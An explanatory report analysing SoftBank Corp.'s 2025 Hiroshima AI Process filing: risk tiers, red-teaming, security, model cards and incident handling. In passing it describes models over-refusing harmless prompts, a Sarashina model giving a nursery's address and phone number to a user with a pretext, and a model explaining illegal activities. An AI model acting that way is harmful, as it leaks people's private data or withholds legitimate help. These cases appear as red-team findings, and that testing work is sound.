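# SoftBank Corp.'s 2025 report under the Hiroshima AI Process reporting framework

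## What the framework asks and how SoftBank Corp. came to file

In April 2025 SoftBank Corp., a Japanese mobile carrier, published a report on how it manages the risks of artificial intelligence. The report answers a public questionnaire from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The questionnaire is the reporting framework of the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP), a Group of Seven (G7) initiative. Organisations use it to describe how they apply the Code of Conduct, a voluntary list of 11 actions for developers of advanced AI that the G7 agreed in October 2023. Filing is voluntary, and each organisation that files (a "filer") writes its own answers.

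### From the summit to the Code of Conduct

The process is named after the G7 summit held in Hiroshima in May 2023, two months after OpenAI released GPT-4. The leaders instructed ministers to discuss issues in generative AI, such as governance, copyright, transparency and disinformation, by the end of the year with help from the OECD. *Hiroshima AI Process and Reporting Framework* (Teramura and Iida, 2025), a set of slides from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC), reproduces the instruction.

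The result that matters most for companies is the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*. By "advanced AI systems" the G7 means the most advanced ones, including foundation models (large general-purpose models on which others build products) and generative AI. In shortened form, the 11 actions are:

1. Identify, evaluate and reduce risks throughout development, before and after release.
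2. Find and fix vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse after release.
3. Publish what systems can do, where they fall short and what they are suitable for.
4. Share information and report incidents, including to governments and researchers.
5. Adopt and disclose policies for AI governance and risk management.
6. Invest in physical security, cybersecurity and protection against insiders.
7. Develop content provenance techniques, such as watermarks, so that users can recognise AI-generated material.
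8. Prioritise research on reducing societal, safety and security risks.
9. Prioritise AI that addresses the world's greatest challenges, such as climate and health.
10. Help develop international technical standards, and adopt them where appropriate.
11. Control the quality of data and protect personal data and intellectual property.

The G7 describes some of these actions in detail. Under action 1, it lists dangers that testing should cover, including help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, and models that copy themselves. Under action 3, it calls for a transparency report on every significant new release. It also uses qualifiers such as "as appropriate" and "where technically feasible" throughout, and asks organisations to act in proportion to the risks, so much of the Code depends on each developer's judgement of what applies to it.

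In the same document, the G7 promised monitoring tools to help keep organisations accountable. Italy, which held the G7 presidency in 2024, followed up by having the OECD draft a questionnaire. According to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024), 20 organisations from 10 countries, including Japan, tested the draft between July and 6 September 2024. The overview lists the countries but not the organisations, so it is unclear from it whether SoftBank Corp. took part. The G7 agreed the final text in December 2024, and the OECD launched the framework on 7 February 2025.

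The OECD's *The G7 Hiroshima AI Process* lists 17 organisations on the task force that informed the framework. Two are Japanese, the electronics company NEC and the telecommunications group NTT. SoftBank Corp., KDDI and Fujitsu are not on the list. NTT, a direct competitor of SoftBank Corp., may therefore have had a better idea of what the questions were meant to find out.

### Seven sections and 39 questions

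The 2025 questionnaire, which the OECD (2026) has since replaced with a streamlined version 2.0, has seven sections. The table gives the number of questions in each and the Code actions the OECD links them to.

| Section | Questions | Code actions | Examples of what the OECD asks about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Risk identification and evaluation | 8 | 1, 4, 6, 10 | Risk categories, testing before release, outside experts |
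| 2. Risk management and information security | 8 | 1, 2, 4, 6, 10, 11 | Bias in data, privacy, copyright, protection of model weights |
| 3. Transparency reporting | 5 | 3, 4, 5, 10, 11 | Technical documentation, sources of training data |
| 4. Governance and incident management | 8 | 2, 4, 5, 10, 11 | Staff training, incident records, disclosure of incidents |
| 5. Content authentication and provenance | 2 | 7, 10 | Telling users about AI, labels and watermarks |
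| 6. Research and investment in safety | 4 | 1, 7, 8 | Safety research, environmental and economic risks |
| 7. Human and global interests | 4 | 9 | Digital literacy, the UN Sustainable Development Goals |

Most questions in the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* are open, with a free text field for the answer. A typical one is "How do testing measures inform actions to address identified risks?" The OECD marked only one question, on the use of incident reports, for a yes or no answer. Some others are also phrased as yes-or-no questions, such as "Does your organization have an insider threat detection program?", but a filer can answer them in one word or in a page.

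The OECD requests more than 39 pieces of information, because some of the 39 questions have several parts. Question 2g (section 2, question g) has five numbered parts on security, including access to unreleased model weights and the frequency of reviews. Question 1e combines three unrelated matters: the metrics a filer uses to evaluate risk, outsiders' access to its reporting channels, and any rewards it offers for responsible disclosure. A filer can therefore answer one part of such a question, skip another, and still leave no field blank.

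The questionnaire is also vaguer than the Code about which risks a filer should address. Question 1a covers how an organisation defines or classifies AI risks, "such as unreasonable risks", but the form doesn't include the list of dangers under action 1 of the Code. A filer can therefore answer 1a by sorting its risks by business sector, without mentioning weapons or self-copying models, though that answer may not address action 1.

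The OECD's form is a more reliable source for the wording of the questions than a filer's page. On SoftBank Corp.'s page, question 2h ends after "emerging risks", leaving out the OECD's wording about misuse and the period after deployment.

Filers decide how long their reports are and what they cover. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, reviewed the 24 reports available by late November 2025, which ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen filers described company-wide practice, ten combined that with documentation of specific models, and one wrote mainly about specific models.

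### SoftBank Corp. and its filing

SoftBank Corp., the telecommunications company that filed the report, had revenue of ¥6,544.3 billion in fiscal 2024 (SoftBank, 2025). Its parent, SoftBank Group Corp., is an investment company that publishes its own annual report and is not on the OECD's list of filers. SB Intuitions, a subsidiary of SoftBank Corp., develops the Sarashina family of Japanese language models, so much of what the OECD asks about model training concerns the subsidiary's work.

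When the framework launched, the OECD (2025) named SoftBank Corp. among 13 companies that had pledged to complete the questionnaire, and set 15 April as the deadline for first reports. Seven of the 13 were Japanese, and MIC's *Launch of the “Reporting Framework” for the International Code of Conduct* (2025) lists the same seven: Fujitsu, KDDI, NEC, NTT, Preferred Networks, Rakuten and SoftBank Corp. Later in the month of the launch, Japan hosted a meeting of governments that support the process. The meeting launched a "Partners' Community" for companies and international organisations, and one of its purposes is to get AI developers to file. Teramura and Iida list SoftBank as a member.

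Judging from the lists, SoftBank Corp. seems to have filed as part of a Japanese effort to make a Japanese initiative work. The company gives no reason in its report. Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi (2025) interviewed it and ten other filers for *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework*, but kept the answers anonymous.

No Japanese AI statute required SoftBank Corp. to file. Japan's parliament enacted the AI Promotion Act on 28 May 2025, six weeks after the report's date, so the answers cannot be evidence of how the company responds to that law.

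The OECD's entry for SoftBank Corp. is dated 16 April 2025, a day after the deadline. It was one of 19 reports in the first round, seven of them from the Japanese companies that had pledged. Of the 13 companies on the OECD's list, only Amazon missed that round, and it filed in October. Teramura and Iida say the 19 reports were published as a group in April, while Bogen and colleagues say the beginning of May. The latest of the 19 entries, Rakuten's, is dated 23 April, which suggests publication in the last third of April.

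SoftBank's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) is fairly short. Bogen and colleagues count 15 pages in their annex, compared with 60 for Microsoft and 10 for Anthropic. SoftBank Corp. describes company-wide practice throughout and names no model, not even Sarashina. It does link once to the blog of its subsidiary SB Intuitions, under the question about sources of training data, so "we" evidently includes the subsidiary there. Elsewhere it is often unclear whether a sentence describes SoftBank Corp.'s review of a commercial service or SB Intuitions' work on a language model.

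The rules do not forbid a company-wide report, and more than half of the filers in the Brookings count took that approach. But the title "Transparency Report" is easy to misunderstand, because the transparency reports that the G7 calls for under action 3 cover particular releases, with their test results and limits. SoftBank Corp.'s filing describes an organisation, so anyone who wants to know how safe a given Sarashina model is will need to look for that model's own documentation.

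### What the OECD checks

The OECD states in its current disclaimer that it "does not review, screen, verify, or redact the content of submissions prior to publication". It adds that a listing does not endorse a filer's practices or certify compliance with the Code. Filers alone are responsible for the accuracy of what they submit.

That wording is stricter than the OECD disclaimer on the original site, which also ruled out endorsement and certification but did not mention the absence of review. In the accompanying FAQ, the OECD promised that its Secretariat would check that the filer came from an eligible country, that all questions had answers, and that links and other supporting materials were accessible. It would not assess substance. Inside Privacy's *OECD launches voluntary reporting framework on AI risk management practices*, a law firm's summary written before the April deadline,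 also includes this promise, so it dates from the start.

The 2025 procedure therefore included a completeness check, at least on paper. The FAQ describes what the Secretariat would do, which is weaker evidence than a record that it did so. The same FAQ remains on the OECD's current site, where it seems to conflict with the disclaimer. The two are consistent if checking for empty fields does not count as reviewing content. SoftBank Corp. would have passed such a check because it entered something under all 39 questions and left only the seven optional comment fields blank.

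The OECD can still ask a filer for supporting information that is not made public. It can also delist a filer that gave inaccurate information, acted inconsistently with its own report, or let more than a year pass without a new one. Because the Secretariat does not assess the substance of reports, someone outside it would presumably have to raise an inaccuracy first. The OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?* analyses the first 20 submissions, but it covers only what filers wrote about themselves.

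### Three checks for a reader

Readers therefore have to judge the report themselves. It helps to check whether each answer addresses the question, whether it describes a current practice or only a plan, and whether an outsider can verify it. The answers below are invented to show how these checks work.

Suppose the OECD asks "How often are security measures reviewed?" and a filer writes, "Security is our highest priority, and a dedicated team protects our systems." That may well be true, but it doesn't say how often reviews happen. "Every quarter, and after any serious incident" would have answered the question. For a bundled question such as 1e, a reader has to check whether each part has been answered.

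A filer can give a relevant answer that describes only plans. For example, a filer asked about watermarks might write, "We are studying labels for AI-generated images and intend to adopt a suitable standard." This may be candid, but it means that users see no label today. Phrases like "we strive to" or "as necessary" are harder to interpret, because a filer could use them whether it does something every day or never. A start date or product name usually removes the doubt.

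Verification is the hardest of the three checks to satisfy. The reply "Our insider threat programme covers every employee with access to model weights" answers the question and describes something in force, but nobody outside the company can confirm it. If the filer instead claimed to publish a model card (a public document on how a model was built, how it was tested and what its limits are) for every model it releases, a reader could compare the cards with the list of releases. A link to a policy proves that the policy exists, but not that staff follow it. An answer that fails this check can still be true. The OECD tells filers to leave out confidential information, and a company has good reasons not to publish the details of its defences. But readers have only the company's word for such an answer, and should give it about as much weight as the company's word on anything else.

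## Checking the answers on risk assessment, testing and security

SoftBank Corp. describes its risk classification in more detail than its testing or security. It sorts AI projects into four levels: Prohibited, High, Mid and Low. SoftBank says that the levels reflect the social and business impact if something goes wrong, and that the definitions are simple enough for ordinary employees to apply.

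### How the four levels work

Staff rate a project on two axes. The first combines the categories in the EU AI Act with a list of high-risk sectors in Japan. The Act, a 2024 European Union law, bans a few uses of AI, such as social scoring, and puts strict duties on others that it calls high-risk. The Japanese sectors are government, finance, energy, transport, telecommunications, broadcasting and healthcare, which SoftBank Corp. takes from the Japanese government's *AI Guidelines for Business* and similar codes. The second axis consists of the company's own criteria, of which it names two, the number of users and revenue.

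The company adds rules for applying the axes in its answer to question 1e. Staff should use projected figures instead of current ones, so that a small pilot expected to grow gets the same scrutiny as a large service. They follow written guidance to keep ratings consistent between departments, and a central unit reassesses "certain risks", which the company doesn't specify.

This does answer question 1a, and the system seems to have been in use when the company filed. SoftBank's *Integrated Report 2025* (2025), written for investors, lists the topics the company's AI Ethics Committee discussed in the previous fiscal year. In March 2025, a month before the filing, the committee discussed the risk-based approach and case studies of risk assessments.

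The classification fits services better than models. A chatbot for a hospital has a sector, a number of users and a revenue forecast, but a general-purpose language model like Sarashina has no sector until someone builds a product on it. SoftBank Corp. does not mention the EU AI Act's separate rules for general-purpose models, or the dangers that the G7 lists under action 1 of the Code, such as help with weapons. SB Intuitions may consider these dangers when it tests its models, but they have no visible place in the four levels.

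### An invented example

Suppose SoftBank Corp. plans a customer-service chatbot for a bank, with 200,000 users in a pilot and 5 million expected later. The bank and the figures are invented, but the steps come from the filing and the *Integrated Report*.

1. **Planning checklist.** The team discusses what could go wrong, using a checklist. SoftBank gives unethical content, copyright infringement and biased data as examples of what it covers. For this chatbot, the team might also worry about wrong answers on fees.
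2. **Assessment.** Finance is on the Japanese list, which points towards High. The EU categories give a milder result: a chatbot that answers questions about lost cards mainly has to tell people that they are talking to a machine, while a system that scores customers' creditworthiness is high-risk. On the second axis, the team enters 5 million users. Assume that the overall rating is High.
3. **Pre-release review.** Engineers test for vulnerabilities and the team submits its checklist. The departments for security, data, legal affairs, intellectual property and AI governance then meet to review the project.
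4. **Executive review.** Because the rating is High, executives join a review meeting and have to confirm the assessment. They can ask lawyers for an opinion.
5. **Monitoring.** After launch, review meetings take place every few months. Staff watch for falling accuracy and for changes in the law.

The filing lists step 4 after the pre-release review, but the *Integrated Report* places it in planning and design. The timing matters because executives can cancel a plan much more cheaply than a finished product. The company may carry out the step at both stages, but it doesn't say so.

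An outsider could not reproduce the rating in step 2, because SoftBank Corp. publishes no thresholds. If "large" meant more than 1 million users, the chatbot would qualify on its forecast but not on its current figure, and if it meant more than 10 million, it would qualify on neither. The company also doesn't explain how the axes combine. If the higher rating is used, a bank chatbot is High whatever its size. If staff weigh one axis against the other, a modest forecast might bring it down to Mid. The same uncertainty exists within the first axis, where the Japanese and European lists give different results for this chatbot.

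The rating determines how much oversight a project gets, because the executive meeting is for high-risk cases and the reviews every few months are especially for those cases. A department that wanted to avoid both would have a reason to forecast a low risk. The central re-rating could catch this if it covers such cases.

SoftBank Corp. already publishes thresholds for its general business risks. Its risk matrix defines four levels of probability, from "likely to occur multiple times a year" down to once every ten years, though its impact levels are vaguer ("tremendous impact on business"). For AI, the company gives only the names of the levels. It also doesn't say how many projects it has rated High or Prohibited, or whether a review has ever stopped one. This information would reveal little about any customer, and it would show whether the process changes decisions.

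### The AI Ethics Committee's part in reviews

The AI Ethics Committee, which SoftBank Corp. mentions in many of its answers, is only an advisory board. In fiscal 2024 it had five internal members and six outside experts in fields including AI ethics, law and finance. The company's Chief Information Security Officer chaired it. SoftBank records four meetings that year, on subjects such as AI regulation, SB Intuitions' language models and the safety of large language models.

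The committee meets four times a year, so it can't review every project. SoftBank Corp. describes it as bringing objectivity to internal rules and to "sampled cases", but doesn't say how it picks the sample or whether it has to follow the committee's advice. Question 1f is about whether outside experts help to identify and evaluate risks, and they appear to do so by commenting on the system and on some examples. The company says it can make most judgements internally and consults specialists such as lawyers when it needs them. It also worked with unnamed outside organisations on the checklists for AI risk.

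### How SoftBank Corp. tests its models

SoftBank Corp. says that it releases commercial services only if they pass quality assurance, but it doesn't publish the standards they have to meet. Staff test in a secure environment, mainly with dummy data.

The company says its staff test generative AI by writing a fixed set of adversarial questions for each predefined risk category, putting them to the model and analysing the answers. Some of this red-teaming is manual, and automated benchmarks supplement it. Both check for harmfulness, bias and invasion of privacy, among other things. Where the model does badly, the safety team creates new training data, trains the model further and tests it again.

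This is a sensible design, and it directly answers question 2b, on how testing leads to action. Fixed questions let a developer compare one version of a model with the next. A known weakness is that if the training data resembles the test questions too closely, the model can learn to handle those questions without becoming safer in general. Developers usually address this by keeping some questions out of training, but the company doesn't say whether it does.

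The filing also leaves unclear how much of the company's AI goes through this cycle. The phrases "for projects involving AI red-teaming" and "when conducting AI red-teaming" imply that some projects do without it, but SoftBank Corp. doesn't explain which ones. It also gives no results, such as the number of questions, the failure rate, or an example of a flaw that testing found and training fixed. Under question 2h, it states that it does not disclose specific details. The "Red Team" that appears later in the filing is a separate group of security specialists who simulate attacks on the company's internal systems.

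SoftBank Corp. cites two academic papers from August 2023 as a foundation for developing its safety evaluation. They are the most concrete clue to what the tests contain.

Wang and colleagues' *Do-Not-Answer* (2023) is a collection of instructions that a responsible model should decline. It has 939 prompts, and *Risk and Response in Large Language Models* (2024), a later paper that describes the dataset, gives the size of the main groups:

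- 248 on information hazards, such as leaks of private data
- 243 on malicious uses
- 176 on discrimination and toxic language
- 117 on harms from the conversation itself, such as emotional dependence

The remaining 155 concern misinformation. Wang and colleagues put the prompts to six language models and sorted the responses into six types, ranging from refusing outright to answering with a disclaimer to doing as asked. They also trained small classifiers to do the sorting, and these judged safety almost as well as GPT-4, which is useful for a developer who wants to run such a test often and cheaply.

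Röttger and colleagues' *XSTest* (2023) measures the opposite mistake, refusing a harmless request because it looks like a harmful one. It has 250 safe prompts and, for contrast, 200 unsafe ones. One version of Meta's Llama 2 model dismissed a question about how to blow up a balloon as "not meaningful", while another answered it. Röttger and colleagues found substantial over-refusal in several leading models of the time, which they attribute to oversensitivity to particular words. Changing a model's standing instructions helped, but not consistently.

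The papers work well together because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on *Do-Not-Answer* but fail every safe prompt in *XSTest*. A developer who uses both can't get a good result that way. The choice suggests that someone at SoftBank Corp. or SB Intuitions had thought about the trade-off between refusing harmful prompts and answering safe ones.

The citation is weak evidence about the company's own tests. SoftBank says it considers risks "in line with" this research, which could mean running the prompts, translating them or borrowing the categories. Both sets of prompts are in English, while the Sarashina models are Japanese. The company also reports joint research on safety benchmarks with Japan's national institute for the study of Japanese, presented in March 2025, and that work may be closer to what it uses. Both papers measure whether a model refuses, not what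 it can do, so a developer worried about offensive hacking would need to test that ability separately.

### The security answers

The table applies the three checks to the replies on security (question 2g) and on rewards for people who report flaws (part of 1e).

| Asked about | SoftBank Corp.'s reply | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity policy | An information security policy, a responsible officer, audits, staff training and control of contractors | In force, and the policy is public, but the reply has little that is specific to AI |
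| Protection of model weights and trade secrets | Minimal access rights for highly confidential information, with multi-factor authentication and encryption "as needed" | Relevant, but doesn't mention weights; an outsider can't verify it |
| Handling of vulnerabilities | Investigates them with government agencies and industry bodies, ranks them and issues orders according to urgency | Answers the question, without deadlines or figures |
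| Frequency of security reviews | "Regularly", and at once after an urgent warning | Gives no frequency |
| Insider threat detection | "We have one." | Answers the question; an outsider can't verify it |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | No programme | Clear and complete |

The largest gap is in the reply on model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, and the OECD asks about them specifically. SoftBank may well treat Sarashina's unreleased weights as highly confidential information, which would make them subject to the access limits, but it doesn't say so. The words "as needed" also leave it unclear whether multi-factor authentication is standard or only occasional.

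The three-word reply on insider threats answers the OECD's question, which was only whether a programme exists. It would be more informative if the company had said whom the programme covers, and in particular whether it includes the researchers at SB Intuitions. The *Integrated Report* gives the reply some support. It lists internal fraud among SoftBank Corp.'s threats and describes monitoring logs from computers, phones and servers for suspicious communication inside and outside the organisation.

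SoftBank Corp. says it offers no rewards to outsiders who report flaws. This is the one plainly unfavourable fact in these answers, and the company deserves some credit for stating it. Outsiders can still report flaws to its computer security incident response team, a channel the company mentions under question 1f. In question 1e, the OECD asks whether reporting channels are open to a diverse set of people, and the company's reply deals with internal stakeholders and executives.

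SoftBank Corp. had better evidence than it gave in its filing, which omits a security certification that would have let readers rely on something besides the company's word. According to SoftBank's *ISO Certifications* (2026), the company has been certified to ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security, since July 2003, and outside auditors check that it complies. The certificate covers the cybersecurity division, several data centres and a department of the AI platform division, among others. However, the published scope does not name SB Intuitions, so the certificate does not show how safe the Sarashina weights are.

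The company's supervision of its subsidiaries therefore matters too, and its record is mixed. In November 2023 its subsidiary LY, which runs the messaging app LINE, announced a leak of user data. The intruders had got in through a company affiliated with NAVER, the South Korean internet group that co-owns LY's parent, and Japan's communications ministry faulted LY for failing to manage that contractor. In an interview in the *Integrated Report*, SoftBank Corp.'s security chief, Tadashi Iida, says the company had stayed out of LY's security because LY is listed, but should have been more involved. The leak was not an AI incident and doesn't contradict the filing. Iida describes closer supervision of unlisted subsidiaries, which include SB Intuitions, through risk assessments, audits, training and seconded specialists.

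The answers on privacy and copyright are less detailed. On privacy, SoftBank Corp. links to its general policies and doesn't explain how it stops a model from revealing personal data. On copyright, it quotes a pledge from its code of conduct to respect intellectual property but doesn't explain what happens to protected works in training data. On bias, it says it uses diverse sources and adjusts the model "as necessary" if tests find a problem.

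### New posts and a certificate since the filing

The company has since reorganised its AI governance. When it published the *Integrated Report*, the office in charge belonged to the AI Technology Division, which also runs the company's AI strategy. A steering committee of four senior officers supervised the office. According to SoftBank's current page, *AI Ethics and Governance*, the IT Strategy Division now has the job, and a Chief AI Governance Officer makes the decisions and oversees how departments carry them out. AI Governance Managers are responsible for managing risk and promoting improvements.

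Moving oversight away from the division that promotes AI is probably an improvement, because that division had an interest in getting projects approved. The new chief, Iida, is also Chief Information Security Officer and Chief Risk Officer, and so can connect the three fields but has less time for each. Kyoko Hoashi, who heads the digital governance division, now chairs the AI Ethics Committee.

SoftBank also gives more detail on its checks than it did in April 2025. For important decisions, staff verify that a person can review or change what the AI produces, to a degree that depends on the risk. They also confirm that the system has a defined purpose and that someone is monitoring its performance. SoftBank still uses the four levels without giving thresholds for them.

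The company has also obtained certification under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems. The certificate covers only the governance framework and processes for managing the AI system behind TASUKI Annotation, a service that prepares data to make generative AI answer more accurately. The page first mentions the certification as part of the company's general governance work and gives its scope further down, so readers could think it covers the whole company. SoftBank Corp. says it will consider certification for other products.

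An independent body has therefore checked how the company manages one AI system, which is more outside verification than the April 2025 answers on AI risk contain. The certificate does not cover Sarashina. Even if it did, it would not show that the model is safe, because a management standard concerns an organisation's procedures.

SoftBank Corp. gives no date for the certificate on its governance page. The AI governance pages of the *Integrated Report* do not mention it, and neither does the list of ISO certifications as of 1 January 2026. This is weak evidence that the certificate dates from 2026, because the list may be incomplete.

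## Checking the answers on transparency, incidents and AI-generated content

Outsiders can check SoftBank Corp.'s answers on transparency more easily than those on security, because the company points to public documents. Question 3a covers whether an organisation publishes clear documentation on the capabilities and limitations of its advanced AI systems. SoftBank replies that it discloses "training environments, model structures, and limitations" in model cards for its publicly available models. It adds that it updates models irregularly and that new cards reflect the updates.

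The OECD also asks which of five kinds of information the public documentation includes. SoftBank Corp. claims three, leaving out red-teaming results and assessments of a model's effects on society, such as bias and threats to privacy. For one of the three, the OECD's wording is evaluations of "potential safety, security, and societal risks", including risks to human rights, but the company's version stops after "potential safety". That may be a copying error, or the company may have meant to claim only safety evaluations.

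### A Sarashina model card

SoftBank Corp. names no model in its filing, so a reader has to pick one. Around the time of the filing, SB Intuitions had 23 public models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. One of them, *Sarashina2.2-3B*, is a small language model with about 3 billion parameters. Its model card has no date, but the file history of a sibling model, *sarashina2.2-1b-instruct-v0.1*, shows that SB Intuitions was editing that model's card in early March 2025, more than a month before the filing.

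SB Intuitions says it trained the 3B model on 10 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) of Japanese, English and computer code from web corpora. It then used synthetic data to improve the model's maths and coding, and finally a small amount of data for "various application tasks". It doesn't name the corpora or explain where the synthetic data came from.

The card gives the model's scores on four Japanese benchmarks: 63.0 and 52.7 on the question-answering tests NIILC and JMMLU, 63.6 on a maths test and 39.0 on a coding test. The model beats Sarashina2-70B, an older model more than 20 times its size, in maths and coding. None of the four benchmarks measures safety. According to the note on limits, the model doesn't yet follow instructions and may produce meaningless, inaccurate, biased or objectionable text.

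| Information on the OECD's list | Does SoftBank Corp. claim to publish it? | What the Sarashina2.2-3B card contains |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations of safety, security and societal risks | Yes, but only for "potential safety" | Nothing |
| Assessments of effects on safety and society | No | A brief warning about biased or objectionable output |
| Results of red-teaming or other pre-release tests | No | Performance scores, but no red-teaming results |
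| Capacities and significant limitations | Yes | Four benchmark scores and a short note on limits |
| Other technical documentation and instructions | Yes | Sample code, an outline of training and the licence |

Two of the three claims are true of this model card, but the one about safety evaluations isn't. The test is a little harsh, because Sarashina2.2-3B is a base model, which only continues text. Developers usually do most of their safety work later, when they train the model to follow instructions.

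By 9 March 2025, SB Intuitions had put a more pointed warning on the card for the chat version, *sarashina2.2-3b-instruct-v0.1*, saying that the model "has limited safety training" and asking developers to tune it with safety in mind before using it. A prospective user learns more from that warning than from SoftBank Corp.'s answer to 3a. The warning also reached more people, since the chat version had 17,300 recent downloads on the April list, compared with 758 for the base model.

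SB Intuitions repeated the warning in its model card for *Sarashina2.2-Vision-3B*, a later model that processes images as well as text. The card outlines five stages of training and compares the model with its rivals on seven benchmarks, but it doesn't give data sources or safety scores.

SB Intuitions does have safety results. Wataoka (2025), a set of slides by the head of its Responsible AI team, describes more than 20 annotators who attack the models daily, working from lists of over 500 risks and 30 styles of attack. The slides include a chart of Sarashina's safety score over time beside two OpenAI models. They also show that an earlier public model, Sarashina2-Vision-14B, explained how to carry out illegal activities shown in pictures, and that the team was revising its training data in response. 3a is about results like these, and someone choosing a model would be more likely to look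 for them in a model card than in slides from a talk.

The phrase "publicly available models" is also unclear. It could mean models that anyone can download, or any model that the public or a customer can use. The difference became more important when SoftBank (2025) announced that businesses could connect to a commercial model, Sarashina mini, from 28 November 2025. If the phrase means only downloadable models, SoftBank Corp. has not promised a model card for Sarashina mini.

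### Evaluation data in place of training data

The clearest mismatch between question and answer in the filing is under question 3d, where the OECD asks about the sources of training data, including the sourcing of annotation. Apart from a link, SoftBank Corp.'s whole reply is "We disclose part of the safety evaluation data and frameworks." Evaluation data are questions that developers use to test a model, but the OECD asked about the data a model learns from.

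A link to the model cards would have been a better answer. "Web corpora" is a thin description of 10 trillion tokens, but it addresses the question. A later presentation to Japan's communications ministry, Wataoka (2025), *LLM開発段階における安全性‧セキュリティ対策* ("Safety and security measures in LLM development"), adds that SB Intuitions filters the data by blocking illegal sites, removing adult content, masking personal information and discarding low-quality text such as endlessly repeated characters. The masking partly fills a gap in the filing's privacy answer, but these filters don't show where the remaining data came from.

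SoftBank Corp.'s link under question 3d leads to a post of 19 March 2025 on SB Intuitions' blog. Wataoka cites the same address for the Japanese Safety Boundary Test, which SB Intuitions developed with the National Institute for Japanese Language and Linguistics. This is the joint research on safety benchmarks that SoftBank Corp. mentions under question 6c. The paper on the test is Kurosawa, Takayama and colleagues (2025), *大規模言語モデルのための日本語安全性境界テスト* ("A Japanese safety boundary test for large language models"). The researchers released part of the dataset and their results on GitHub.

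The Japanese test, like *XSTest*, covers both harmful requests and harmless ones that resemble them. One harmless prompt is about robbing a bank in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. Kurosawa and colleagues combined five types of prompt, such as fiction, history and requests to rewrite a text, with 12 categories of risk. They used one safe and one unsafe prompt for each of the 60 combinations, 120 in total.

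The design also shows that SB Intuitions built on *Do-Not-Answer* and *XSTest*, the two papers that SoftBank Corp. cites, as the filing suggests. Kurosawa and colleagues adapted their risk categories from *Do-Not-Answer* and the pairing of safe and unsafe prompts from *XSTest*. They changed the prompt types because some in *XSTest* depend on features of English. In his presentation to the ministry, Wataoka lists the boundary test among six safety benchmarks, along with an internal version of *Do-Not-Answer*.

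Kurosawa and colleagues gave the prompts to eight models and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, grade each answer from 0 to 3. GPT-4o itself came first with 2.51, followed by the Chinese model Qwen2.5 with 2.35. The lowest score was 2.06. On safe prompts, the models did worst when asked to rewrite an offensive text, for example in a different style.

These scores are rough. Three people graded a sample of the answers, and the researchers describe their agreement with GPT-4o and with one another as low. The researchers then corrected some flaws in the grading instructions, which raised GPT-4o's own score to 2.67, an increase as large as its original lead over Qwen2.5. GPT-4o was also grading its own answers, and SB Intuitions' researchers have studied bias in this kind of automatic grading.

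None of the eight models was a Sarashina model. The reason may be innocent, since the team chose the latest versions available on 22 December 2024, when SB Intuitions was still preparing its Sarashina2.2 chat models for release in early March. But the safety evaluation SoftBank Corp. links to therefore contains no evidence about the safety of its own models. Other developers can use the released prompts to test their own systems. The company didn't publish a score for a Sarashina model, but an outsider could run the prompts on a downloadable one and publish the result.

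SB Intuitions has continued this line of work. *WildGuardTestJP*, by Kavumba, Bertolissi and colleagues, presents a Japanese benchmark for guardrail models, which screen prompts and replies for harmful content. It reports that guardrails designed mainly for English do worse on Japanese. In February 2026 the company began joint research on language model safety with Japan's National Institute of Information and Communications Technology (NICT). NICT (2026) says it brings expertise in detecting and suppressing inappropriate outputs.

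### No incidents so far

SoftBank states under questions 4d and 4f that it has had no incidents. If one occurs, staff will follow the company's existing response flow, and the reporting procedures are in access-controlled storage. For a "significant" incident, the company plans to disclose information promptly through press releases, announcements and notices to customers "as needed".

The statement that there have been no incidents may well be true, but readers can learn little from it because SoftBank Corp. doesn't define an incident. Suppose the invented bank chatbot from earlier quotes the wrong fee to 300 customers. One company might record this as an AI incident, while another files 300 ordinary complaints and reports no incidents. Both companies would be reporting honestly, and their counts would differ only because the second defines an incident more narrowly.

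A real test case from SB Intuitions raises the same problem. In Wataoka's slides, an annotator poses as an actor who has lost a phone and can't remember where their daughter's nursery is. Sarashina gives a nursery's name, address and telephone number. The team counted this as a successful attack and wrote a safer reply for training. If a commercial service had given a member of the public that answer, SoftBank Corp. might have called it a privacy incident or just a flaw to fix in the next version, and its filing doesn't make clear which.

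The company has criteria for assessing the impact of incidents and says under question 1e that it shares them with internal stakeholders and executives. Publishing them would make the count of zero meaningful. Readers would also need to know whether the count includes subsidiaries such as SB Intuitions, and how the company finds out about problems that no one reports.

SoftBank Corp. has since described its procedure in more detail on its current governance page. For a concern about inappropriate use, the chair of the AI Ethics Committee works with the heads of the departments involved to assess the risk and respond. For a "significant ethical or social incident", the company will set up an Emergency Response Headquarters, led by its President, to coordinate with people inside and outside the company and, when necessary, report to government ministries and agencies.

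This improves on the 2025 answer by showing who would be in charge and adding the government as a recipient of reports, but it is still a plan for a future event. SoftBank Corp. sets no threshold for "significant" and no deadline for reporting, so an outsider couldn't easily show that the company had failed to follow the procedure. The passage also leaves out the 2025 filing's promise of press releases and notices to customers, though the company may still intend to issue them.

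### Telling users about AI and marking what it produces

Section 5 of the questionnaire has two questions that are easy to confuse. Question 5a is about whether people know that they are dealing with an AI system, and question 5b is about whether they can recognise AI-generated material, including after it has left the service that made it. A notice above a chat window addresses the first question, but it is lost when a user copies an AI-generated picture from that window and posts it elsewhere. The picture needs its own label or a watermark, which is a hidden pattern that software can detect.

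SoftBank Corp.'s internal guidelines "make it a principle" to explain to users that a service uses advanced AI. The wording leaves room for exceptions, which the company doesn't describe, and the guidelines are not public. But outsiders can check this answer better than most of the others, because they can open a SoftBank Corp. service and look for the explanation.

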